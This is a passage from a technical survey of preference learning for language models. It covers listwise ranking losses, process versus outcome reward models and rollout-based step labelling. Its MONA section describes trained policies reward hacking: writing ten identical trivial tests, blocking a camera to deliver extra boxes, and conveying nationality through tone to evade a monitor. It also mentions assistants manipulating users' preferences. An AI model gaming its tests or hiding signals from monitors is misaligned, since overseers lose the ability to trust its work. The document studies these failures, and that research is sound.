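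Ranking more of the answers helped little or not at all. With the logit model, picking only the best of five did slightly better than ranking the top two on every measure except Arena-Hard, where it scored 35.6% against 35.8%. With the Mallows model, the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 51.2% for the best answer alone, 53.0% for the top two, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the full ranking. The Arena-Hard score was highest for the top three, at 37.7%, only half a point above the top two. Tang and Feng suggest that lower-ranked answers are harder to tell apart, so ranking them adds noise.

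### Near-copies and irrelevant alternatives

The logit model assumes that the odds between two answers don't depend on which other answers are available. This assumption, called independence from irrelevant alternatives, can fail when two answers are nearly identical. Suppose A and B are equally good, so each has a predicted share of one half. If we add A′, a near-copy of A with the same reward, the model gives each answer a third, so B's share falls. But if half the labelers prefer B's approach, they will still pick B, and the others will divide their choices between A and A′.

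Fitting the model to such choices distorts the rewards. If labelers pick B half the time and each copy a quarter of the time, the fitted strength of B is twice that of A. The model then predicts that B beats A in 67% of direct comparisons, but the true figure is 50%. Full rankings cause the opposite error. Half the labelers rank both copies above B, and the Plackett-Luce fit predicts that B beats A only 44% of the time. Splitting the same rankings into pairs gives the correct 50%. This is a practical concern for ranked training because several samples from one policy can easily include near-copies.

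The Mallows model does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the odds of choosing one answer over another depend on how many answers lie between them in the central ranking. However, it still treats a copy as a separate answer. If φ = 0.5 and the central ranking puts A above B, B has a one-third chance of being ranked first. Inserting A′, a copy of A, just below A lowers that chance to one seventh, while a logit model that started from the same probabilities would lower it to one fifth. The Mallows model's advantage is its tolerance of noisy labels.

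### Mixtures for raters who disagree

In the duplicate example, the labelers belong to two groups with different tastes, and a single reward per answer averages over them. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models gives each group its own rewards:

P(ranking) = α₁P₁(ranking) + … + α_g P_g(ranking)

where g is the number of groups, α is a group's share of the raters and P is that group's Plackett-Luce model. One group can now value A and A′ highly while the other values B. Adding the copy takes choices only from A, and B keeps its half.

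*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits such mixtures to language models. Each group has its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a shared base model. Training alternates between estimating the probability that each group produced each ranking and updating each group's adapter on the rankings, weighted by those probabilities.

Short rankings may not contain enough information to find the groups. Suppose half the raters rank four answers A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If each rater sees only two or three of the answers, the data look the same as if the halves had ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Only a ranking of all four shows whether raters who put A above B also put C above D. In general, when rankings contain fewer than 2g answers, two different mixtures of g groups can produce identical data. In a simulation with three or four groups,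 using pairwise comparisons to recover the groups worked no better than guessing.

MoPLEx lengthens the rankings by sampling more answers from the base model and placing them, unordered, below the labeled ones. In a check on UltraFeedback, more than 81% of these answers scored below the existing ones. Li and colleagues prove that longer rankings can identify the groups, but their proof covers rankings in which a generated answer can take any place. In training, the generated answers always come last, so they add no information about how the raters differ, though they may still help the fit in other ways.

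The experiments used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and data with known groups. In UltraFeedback, the groups were four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, each with its own ranking of the same four answers. In Persona, which has only pairwise comparisons, the groups were 12 demographic profiles. MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of UltraFeedback's rankings and 57.1% of Persona's to the right group, compared with 27.2% and 19.6% for the best mixture of Bradley-Terry models. MoPLEx also predicted the order of two answers correctly 75.0% of the time on UltraFeedback and 76.4% on Persona, compared with 63.3% and 57.7% for the best competing method on each.

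Li and colleagues then removed one component at a time on UltraFeedback. The accuracy of predicted orders fell from 75.0% to 65.5% when they replaced the mixture with a single Plackett-Luce model, to 70.7% when they left out the generated answers, and to 71.6% when they kept the mixture but split the rankings into pairs. That last loss, 3.4 points, is close to the two to three points by which results varied between random seeds. Modelling the disagreement thus mattered much more than using the full-ranking likelihood.

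### Extra answers or a better loss

RCPO's main comparison changes both the number of answers and the loss, so separating their effects takes experiments that hold one fixed. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) sampled eight answers per prompt and trained on the same eight with different losses. They treated alignment as a problem in learning to rank, the field behind search engines, where the top results matter most.

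Their method, LiPO-λ, uses DPO's pairwise loss but multiplies each pair by a weight:

weight = | 2^ψᵢ − 2^ψⱼ | · | 1/log(1 + τᵢ) − 1/log(1 + τⱼ) |

Here ψ is an answer's quality label, between 0 and 1, and τ is its current place in the policy's own ranking. For the same difference in quality, a pair in places 1 and 2 gets about 20 times the weight of a pair in places 7 and 8. The quality labels also show how far apart the answers are, which order alone does not. Labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 give the same ranking as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, but the second set is close to a three-way tie.

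On a summarisation task with a 770-million-parameter policy, a judge model preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer 67.1% of the time after training with DPO on all pairs, 67.1% with Plackett-Luce and 68.3% with LiPO-λ. On a dialogue task the figures were 44.8%, 43.3% and 47.9%. With the same eight answers, Plackett-Luce's full-ranking likelihood had no advantage over DPO on pairs, while LiPO-λ's weights added one to three points. Human raters favoured LiPO-λ more clearly, choosing its summaries as the best of the three 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett-Luce.

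In *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025) instead train on normalized discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of ranking quality. It adds up the answers' quality, giving less weight to lower places, and divides by the best possible total. For three answers with labels 1, 0.5 and 0, swapping the top two lowers the measure from 1 to 0.83, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.96. The measure jumps when two answers change places and is flat otherwise, so Zhao and colleagues replace sorting with a smooth approximation. Making the approximation more exact tended to give worse policies, partly because it brought back the flat stretches.

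Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) compared these losses on Mistral-7B in an earlier version of the paper, *Ordinal Preference Optimization*. The table gives the average of four win rates against the model before preference training.

| Loss | Answers per prompt | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 2 | 67.4% |
| DPO, best against each other answer | 8 | 79.2% |
| DPO, all pairs | 8 | 78.3% |
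| Plackett-Luce | 8 | 79.4% |
| LiPO-λ weights | 8 | 80.7% |
| Ranking metric | 8 | 80.9% |

Training DPO on eight answers instead of two raised its score by about 11 points. Changing the loss while keeping all eight answers added at most another 3. Extra answers helped less on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, where using all pairs raised DPO from 57.1% to 58.7% and the ranking metric reached 60.2%.

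*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) compared pairwise DPO with Plackett-Luce after the same number of training steps. It measured how well each policy's probabilities reproduced the target ranking of five answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Plackett-Luce scored slightly higher at all three model sizes (0.113 against 0.100, 0.047 against 0.042, and 0.453 against 0.448).

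RCPO's Mallows results are the main evidence that the loss can matter more than the number of answers. A policy trained with the Mallows loss on the same best and worst answers as DPO reached a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 48.7%, 8.5 points above DPO. The logit model gained 7.8 points when it was trained to pick the best of five answers instead of the better of two. So on this measure, changing the loss helped about as much as adding answers. After correction for length, however, the same Mallows policy was 1.9 points behind DPO. Haldar and colleagues also found that the Mallows loss gave higher win rates than Plackett-Luce on all four models they tested, by 2 to 14 points, but those win rates were not corrected for length.

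Most of the reliable gain comes from training on more answers per prompt. The Plackett-Luce likelihood adds little over training on the same answers as pairs, and weighting the top of the list more heavily gives a modest improvement. Nearly all this evidence comes from rankings made by reward models. Liu and colleagues ran one small test on human rankings of three answers per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons, DPO on all pairs 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. The test had only 155 prompts, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores is five or six prompts.

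## Human labels on each reasoning step: the DeepMind and OpenAI studies

Rankings compare whole answers, but people can also judge each step of a worked solution to a mathematics problem, which shows where the errors are in a wrong solution. Two experiments, by DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, established this kind of labeling for language models. Both compared feedback on each step (process supervision) with feedback on the final answer alone (outcome supervision). Their results differed on whether step labels lead to more correct answers.

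### DeepMind's grade-school experiment

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. They measured two kinds of error on 1,319 test problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answers incorrectly. Trace error is the share of solutions with correct answers that contain at least one wrong step. They estimated trace error by having people check 200 solutions with correct answers from each model.

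In one of the problems, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained only on final answers calculated 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the 6 and answered 12. A program that checks only the final answer accepts this solution, even though a student could not learn from its reasoning.

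Annotators compared the model's solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the correct solution. They labeled every step before the mistake "correct", and the mistaken step and everything after it "incorrect". Each label therefore indicates whether the solution is correct up to and including that step. If the model gets 17 + 26 wrong and then subtracts 3 correctly, the subtraction is still labeled "incorrect".

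Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the qualifying test. After removing unreliable work, the researchers had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels, which they used to train a process reward model (PRM). For the outcome reward model (ORM), they sampled 96 solutions to each training problem and automatically labeled every step by whether the final answer was right. Because the human dataset was so small, they started the PRM from the ORM's weights. The PRM had therefore been trained on outcome labels too, which made a large difference between the two models less likely.

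The training arms also ranged from outcome-based to process-based. In the most outcome-based arm, the policy started from a prompt with five worked examples and sampled 96 solutions per problem. The researchers fine-tuned it on the solutions with the right answer, then repeated the cycle. In another arm, the policy imitated GSM8K's human-written solutions, which is process supervision because a person supplied every step. In two other kinds of arm, the policy imitated outputs selected by a reward model. The ORM selected the best of 96 whole solutions, while the PRM selected the best of 96 candidates for the next step and the policy continued from there.

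At test time, the researchers sampled 96 solutions from each policy and chose a final answer by majority vote or by a vote weighted by reward-model scores.

| What the policy imitated | Vote | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own right-answer solutions | Majority | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own right-answer solutions | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
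| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Solutions chosen by the ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then solutions chosen by the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then steps chosen by the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With the same kind of vote, training on correct final answers gave a final-answer error rate within two percentage points of training on human solutions. It also needed only one to four tokens of supervision per question instead of hundreds. But many more of its correct answers had faulty reasoning, 19.8% against 11.4% with a majority vote and 12.4% against 4.4% with the outcome reward model (ORM).

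The trace errors are imprecise because raters often disagreed about solutions with correct answers. The ORM's 4.4% would be 0.6% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 8.3% if one rater were enough. The difference between the ORM's 4.4% and the PRM's 3.5% is therefore only weak evidence of a real difference.

Final-answer error was nearly equal because a wrong step in grade-school arithmetic seldom leads to the right number, so keeping only solutions with right answers keeps mostly sound reasoning. The exceptions, such as the face-mask solution, do not raise final-answer error, because their answers are right. But the policy learns to imitate them, and they count toward trace error.

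The ORM also behaved somewhat like a process model, although it was trained on whether the final answer was right. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer internally. This would explain why using the ORM to choose training solutions, instead of accepting every solution with a right answer, cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human step labels.

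They warned that this may not hold outside mathematics. An assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings, so a model trained to predict those ratings could learn to reward manipulation.

### PRM800K: 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with about 80 times as many step labels. They used MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned to write one step per line. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

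Labelers gave each step one of three labels:

- **Positive:** the step is correct, reasonable and makes progress towards the solution.
- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but makes no progress. In practice, labelers also used this label for subtly misleading steps and for valid steps that were poor suggestions.
- **Negative:** any other step.

The neutral label let the researchers decide later whether to count doubtful steps as good or bad. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because a reference solution might have biased them towards one method.

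For nearly all of the dataset, labelers stopped at the first negative step. This kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of feedback show that every step of a correct solution is right, but when a solution is wrong, outcome feedback shows only that it contains a mistake, while process feedback also locates the first one. Stopping there also kept the labeling effort similar, because without an answer key, a person judging a whole solution has to look for its first mistake anyway.

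Lightman and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, scored them with their current PRM and sent labelers the highest-scoring ones that had a wrong final answer. The PRM must have misscored at least one step in each of these. They avoided random sampling because labeling obvious mistakes would have improved the PRM little. They repeated the process for ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. Only 13% of the solutions labeled in this phase ended in a correct answer, but 74% of the labeled steps were correct, since a convincing wrong solution usually begins with correct steps.

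In a later simulation with smaller models, choosing convincing wrong solutions to label was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. Retraining between rounds was unstable and brought no gain.

### The loss for each step

The PRM reads the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, then predicts that step's label. Training minimises

loss = − Σₜ log p( label of step t | problem, steps 1 to t )

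If there are only two labels, correct (y = 1) and incorrect (y = 0), this becomes the standard loss for yes-or-no classification. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write it for one step as

−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)

where r is the predicted probability that the step is correct.

Suppose the PRM gives the steps of a four-step solution probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.90, and a labeler accepts the first two and rejects the third. The loss is 0.051 + 0.105 + 0.357 = 0.513. The fourth step adds nothing because labeling stopped at the third. If the PRM had given the third step 0.90, that step would have added 2.30 instead of 0.357.

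A step label is an absolute judgment, unlike a comparison between two answers, so it fixes the overall level of the scores. If the predictions are well calibrated, a score of 0.90 means the same on an algebra problem as on a geometry problem.

Most labeled steps are correct, so accuracy per step can be misleading. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 11.2% of 1,152 steps from a sample of 150 PRM800K test problems. A model that approved every step would be right 89% of the time but catch no mistakes.

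### Best-of-n results

Lightman and colleagues tested the PRM with best-of-n sampling on 500 held-out MATH problems. They sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem from a fixed policy and checked the final answer of the solution the PRM scored highest. They did not train the policy with reinforcement learning, which can teach a policy to exploit errors in the step scores.

The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of the problems. It beat the ORM and majority voting at every n, and its lead grew as n increased. The ORM was only slightly better than majority voting. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's choices became slightly worse with more samples, which suggests that it scored some wrong solutions too highly. The PRM's choices did not get worse with more samples on these problems.

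They also compared the three methods on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, with 100 samples per problem.

| Exam | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

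The PRM did best on every exam, although its lead over majority voting in physics was only two problems. The ORM scored below majority voting on all three AP exams and above it overall only because of the AMC competitions. AMC problems are hard enough that the most common answer is often wrong, so voting works badly on them.

A good PRM can identify a correct answer even when the policy almost never produces one. On one trigonometry problem, about one in a thousand samples was correct, and the PRM scored a correct one highest out of 1,860.

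The PRM also missed some subtle mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counted five ways for this to happen out of 30, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either one. The PRM accepted this step and the final answer of 1/6, although the correct answer is 1/3.

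### Holding the data fixed

These results do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set had 100 random samples per problem and was about ten times as large as PRM800K, which consisted mostly of wrong solutions that the researchers had chosen to be informative. Solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning also counted as correct in the ORM's training set.

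Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with models pretrained on roughly 200 times less compute. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained three kinds of reward model on exactly the same solutions. The large PRM stood in for human labelers, whose time would have cost too much, and any step to which it gave more than a 20% chance of being negative counted as wrong. The three kinds of label were:

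- the large PRM's label for each step, up to the first mistake;
- a single label for the whole solution, "correct" only if the large PRM accepted every step;
- a single label based on whether the final answer was right.

When the reward models chose among 500 solutions, those trained on step labels did best at every dataset size, followed by those trained on the large PRM's whole-solution labels and then those trained on final-answer checks. Final-answer checks did worse than the PRM's whole-solution labels because they accept solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The step labels and the PRM's whole-solution labels rest on the same judgments of the same solutions, so the advantage of step labels must come from showing where the mistake is.

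Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to credit assignment. On a hard problem, most sampled solutions contain an error somewhere, so a label marking one as wrong adds little information. An ORM has to use many such labels to infer where the errors are. The controlled comparison still has a weakness, because a model supplied the labels and its mistakes may differ from people's.

The same experiment suggests why DeepMind found a near tie between step labels and outcome labels. A small number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels did better only with more data. DeepMind had compared 1,560 human-labeled solutions with 96 samples for each of 7,118 problems. OpenAI graded its chosen solutions by final answer alone, so it did not repeat DeepMind's measurement of faulty reasoning behind right answers.

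### From step scores to one solution score

Best-of-n sampling needs one score per solution, but a PRM returns one per step, so Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities. For the four-step solution above, the product is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.23. Other common rules take the minimum, the mean or the last score. The table shows the scores from all four rules for this solution and two others.

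| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 for each of 3 steps | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 for each of 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The product is higher for the three-step solution than for the ten-step one, while the minimum and the mean are higher for the ten-step one. The mean is also higher for the solution with the doubtful third step than for the three-step solution, because the doubtful solution's other steps have high scores. The last score does not reflect the doubtful step.

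The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the labels mean. In PRM800K, the steps before a labeled step are nearly always acceptable, because labeling stops at the first mistake. Each score therefore estimates the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, and multiplying these chances gives the probability that the whole solution is correct. DeepMind's labels show whether the solution was correct up to and including each step, so the last score already covers every step, and multiplying the scores would count an early mistake several times.

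Other PRMs learn from automatic labels that estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that for these PRMs, the last step's score works much better than the product or minimum of all the step scores. It also reports that the product or minimum works better when the labels come from people or from a language model acting as judge.

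The method of combining step scores sometimes matters little. When neutral steps counted as positive, the OpenAI PRM solved 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When they counted as negative, it solved 77.4% and 77.8%. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found average differences of at most one point between the last score and the product across three policies. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean and the minimum worked well but the maximum did poorly, since one good step cannot make up for an error elsewhere.

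The product is biased against long solutions because every extra factor below 1 lowers it. Leaving out a step therefore raises the score, even if the step was sound. In the four-step example, deleting the final step raises the product from 0.23 to 0.26. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for n steps, falls from 0.69 to 0.64 because the deleted step scored above average. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) tested the effect of deleting steps on 14 combinations of PRM and benchmark, and the product was more sensitive than the geometric mean in all of them.

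### The safety argument for judging steps

Outcome supervision rewards whatever reaches the desired result, including methods that the developer would reject. Process supervision rewards reasoning that an overseer approves. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presents this as an alignment benefit, because the model learns to produce reasoning that people endorse. Lightman and colleagues add that safety methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, but that step labels had improved it. Developers would therefore have a reason to adopt the safer method even if they cared only about performance.

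Uesato and colleagues make a more specific argument about tampering, in which a model corrupts the source of its own feedback. An assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction over many conversations could learn to shift the user's preferences towards things that are easier to provide. If the user instead rates each action separately, and later ratings do not affect the reward for earlier actions, training gives the assistant no reason to do this.

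The argument holds only if the overseer can recognise a good step. Uesato and colleagues point out that in chip design, outcome feedback needs only measurements such as power consumption and chip area, while process feedback needs a person with detailed expert knowledge. Neither study properly tested the safety claim, because OpenAI did not train a policy against its PRM, and a model has no way to tamper with anything when solving DeepMind's grade-school problems.

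### MONA: approval without later rewards

A policy that receives a reward at every step can still learn to set up a later reward hack, because the V(after) term in a step's advantage includes the rewards expected after that step. Training therefore makes an innocent-looking step more likely if it helps the policy exploit the reward later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this link. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the policy chooses each action a in state s to maximise

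r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

where r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work. The later outcome never changes the reward for the earlier action. DeepMind's 2022 arm with PRM-chosen steps already resembled this, because it treated each step as a separate episode, although its PRM had inherited weights from an outcome model.

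In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but did not check whether the tests covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of the policy's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained one set of policies with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, using the same rewards.

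After about 500 training steps, the ordinary policy was cheating. When asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. Each test was correct, so the test-writing step earned a high score. Ordinary training also passed the reward for the code back to that step, which favoured tests that were easy to satisfy. The MONA policy wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA policies earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setup was artificial in one way, because the prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer. Without that instruction, the model was too good at these problems for training to improve it.

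The gridworld experiment used a longer sequence of actions. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, and the designers want the agent to deliver only one. The agent can earn more by using a box to block the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera loses a little reward at first and leads to more only later, so ordinary reinforcement learning rewards it through V(after). Under MONA, the approval came from the value function of a policy that delivers one box, so blocking the camera earned no approval.

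Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports results from the released data for agents trained with PPO. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

This overseer had access to the right solution, which real overseers often will not have. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained on examples of intended and hacking behaviour. The best run still showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low figure may be due to too little training rather than a flaw in the learned overseer.

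MONA's protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In a third experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. MONA prevented this, except when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions that a frozen model made from each summary. They therefore advise against step rewards computed from outcomes, including automatic labels based on sampled continuations. More generally, rewarding written reasoning may make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its answers.

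MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, a policy could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns their answers. It could also learn to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good.

The method also reduces performance, because it doesn't reward good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In theory, a perfect overseer would prevent this loss of performance, and approval based on an expert's value function yields a policy at least as good as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most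 reward hacking in other ways.

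## Math-Shepherd: step labels from sampled continuations

The automatic labels that Farquhar and colleagues advised against became common because human step labels, like those in PRM800K, are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labelers with sampling, which works for any problem with a known final answer.

They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure it, they cut a solution off after that step and have a language model, the sampler, finish it N times. They then compare the final answers of these N rollouts with the known one. This gives two possible labels:

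soft label = (rollouts that reach the known answer) / N

hard label = "good" if at least one rollout reaches the known answer, otherwise "bad"

Suppose that N = 8 and that part of a solution gives these results.

| Rollouts start after | Reach the known answer | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | good |
| Step 3 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | good |
| Step 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 | bad |

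The soft labels show that success became much less likely at step 3. That step may contain a mistake that two of the rollouts corrected, or it may be a valid step on a harder route. Steps 2 and 3 both have the hard label "good", so the hard labels don't reflect this drop. The fall from 0.75 to 0.25 gives a rough estimate of step 3's advantage, −0.50, which some later methods use as the reward. A soft label from eight rollouts has a standard error of about 0.15 at these values.

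The PRM then learns from these labels with the same yes-or-no loss used for human labels. Wang and colleagues used hard labels, which let them train the PRM as an ordinary language model that predicts one of two marker tokens after each step. They sampled up to 30 solutions to each training problem and ran eight rollouts from every step, using a 7-billion-parameter sampler. This produced about 440,000 labeled solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH. If the average solution had six steps, the labels required about 21 million rollouts.

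### Math-Shepherd's results

Wang and colleagues first used the PRM to choose among 256 sampled solutions per problem, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. The table gives the accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

| Policy | Majority vote | ORM | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

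On GSM8K, the PRM beat the ORM by only 0.7 to 1.4 points. Math-Shepherd's results were strong for open models in 2023, but by January 2025 a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 87% of MATH with a majority vote over eight samples.

Math-Shepherd also trained a policy against the step scores, which OpenAI's study had not done. Its version of PPO gives a reward at the end of each step instead of only at the end of the answer.

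| Training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| More fine-tuning on selected samples of its own | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with an ORM | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with step rewards | 84.1% | 33.0% |

PPO scored about two points higher with step rewards than with an ORM. But the PRM became less useful as the policy improved. Before reinforcement learning, choosing solutions with the PRM scored 37.3% on MATH, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the PRM scored 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model was too weak to supervise the stronger policy, and left repeated rounds of reward-model training to future work.

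Math-Shepherd checked its labels against hand judgments of 160 GSM8K steps. With a 70-billion-parameter sampler and four rollouts per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. More rollouts made them less accurate, because a wrong step then has more chances to reach the right answer and be labeled "good". In the earlier example, where the policy added 17 and 26 and got 33, only 5% of rollouts from that step reached the right answer. The chance that this step gets the hard label "good" is 19% with four rollouts, 34% with eight and 96% with 64.

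Soft labels moved closer to the human judgments with more rollouts, because in a case like this one extra rollouts bring the estimate nearer to 0.05. Even so, PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

### OmegaPRM: searching for the first error

Testing every step wastes rollouts if the aim is to find the first mistake. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, find it with a binary search. Suppose that an eight-step solution has a wrong final answer and that its first mistake is at step 7. Their algorithm, OmegaPRM, would proceed as follows:

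1. It samples rollouts after step 4. A quarter of them succeed, so it treats steps 1 to 4 as correct and looks in steps 5 to 8.
2. It samples rollouts after step 6. Half of them succeed, which leaves steps 7 and 8.
3. It samples rollouts after step 7. None succeeds, so it marks step 7 as the first mistake.

With eight rollouts per test, the search takes 24 rollouts, while testing all eight steps takes 64. For M steps and k rollouts per test, the number of rollouts grows in proportion to k log M instead of kM. Luo and colleagues divided solutions into about 16 pieces, so the search needs 32 rollouts instead of 128.

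The search depends on each test being right. If the first mistake is at step 3 but one rollout from step 4 happens to reach the correct answer anyway, the algorithm moves to the second half of the solution and never returns to the first.

OmegaPRM also saves rollouts by storing them in a tree and reusing them. When some rollouts from a point succeed and others fail, each failure is a new wrong solution to search. The algorithm prefers failures from points where success was likely, for the same reason that OpenAI's researchers sent convincing wrong solutions to their labelers. It ranks them partly by

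0.5^(1 − s) · 0.9^(length / 500)

where s is the share of rollouts from that point that succeeded and length is the failed rollout's length in tokens. A 500-token failure scores 0.76 if s is 0.75, but only 0.54 if s is 0.25. Another term favours points that the search has seldom visited.

With the same computing budget, testing every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million. Many of OmegaPRM's labels share the same opening steps, so the 75-fold difference overstates the gain in information. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of OmegaPRM's labels.

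They then used the PRM's scores to weight a vote over 64 samples per problem. Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 69.4% with OmegaPRM's weights, 67.6% with weights from a PRM trained on PRM800K and 67.2% with an unweighted vote. Luo and colleagues present the result as an improvement from 51% to 69.4%, but 51% is the model's accuracy without voting, so most of the gain comes from unweighted voting.

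### A chance of success, not a judgment of correctness

A rollout label estimates the value of a partial solution, which depends on the sampler as well as on the steps so far. Suppose one solution copies a number wrongly from the problem, and another correctly sets up a difficult integral. A strong sampler may correct the copying error in six of eight rollouts and solve the integral in five of eight, so both steps get the hard label "good". A weak sampler may fail all eight rollouts in both cases, so both steps get the label "bad". With either sampler, the hard labels don't distinguish the wrong step from the right one.

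Rollouts can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions with correct final answers, written by open models from the Qwen and Llama families. On GSM8K, 3.5% of these solutions contained a wrong step. The share was higher on datasets of harder competition problems, at 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The near tie that DeepMind found on grade-school problems is therefore weak evidence about harder ones, where a right answer is a much less reliable sign of sound reasoning.

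### ProcessBench's task and metric

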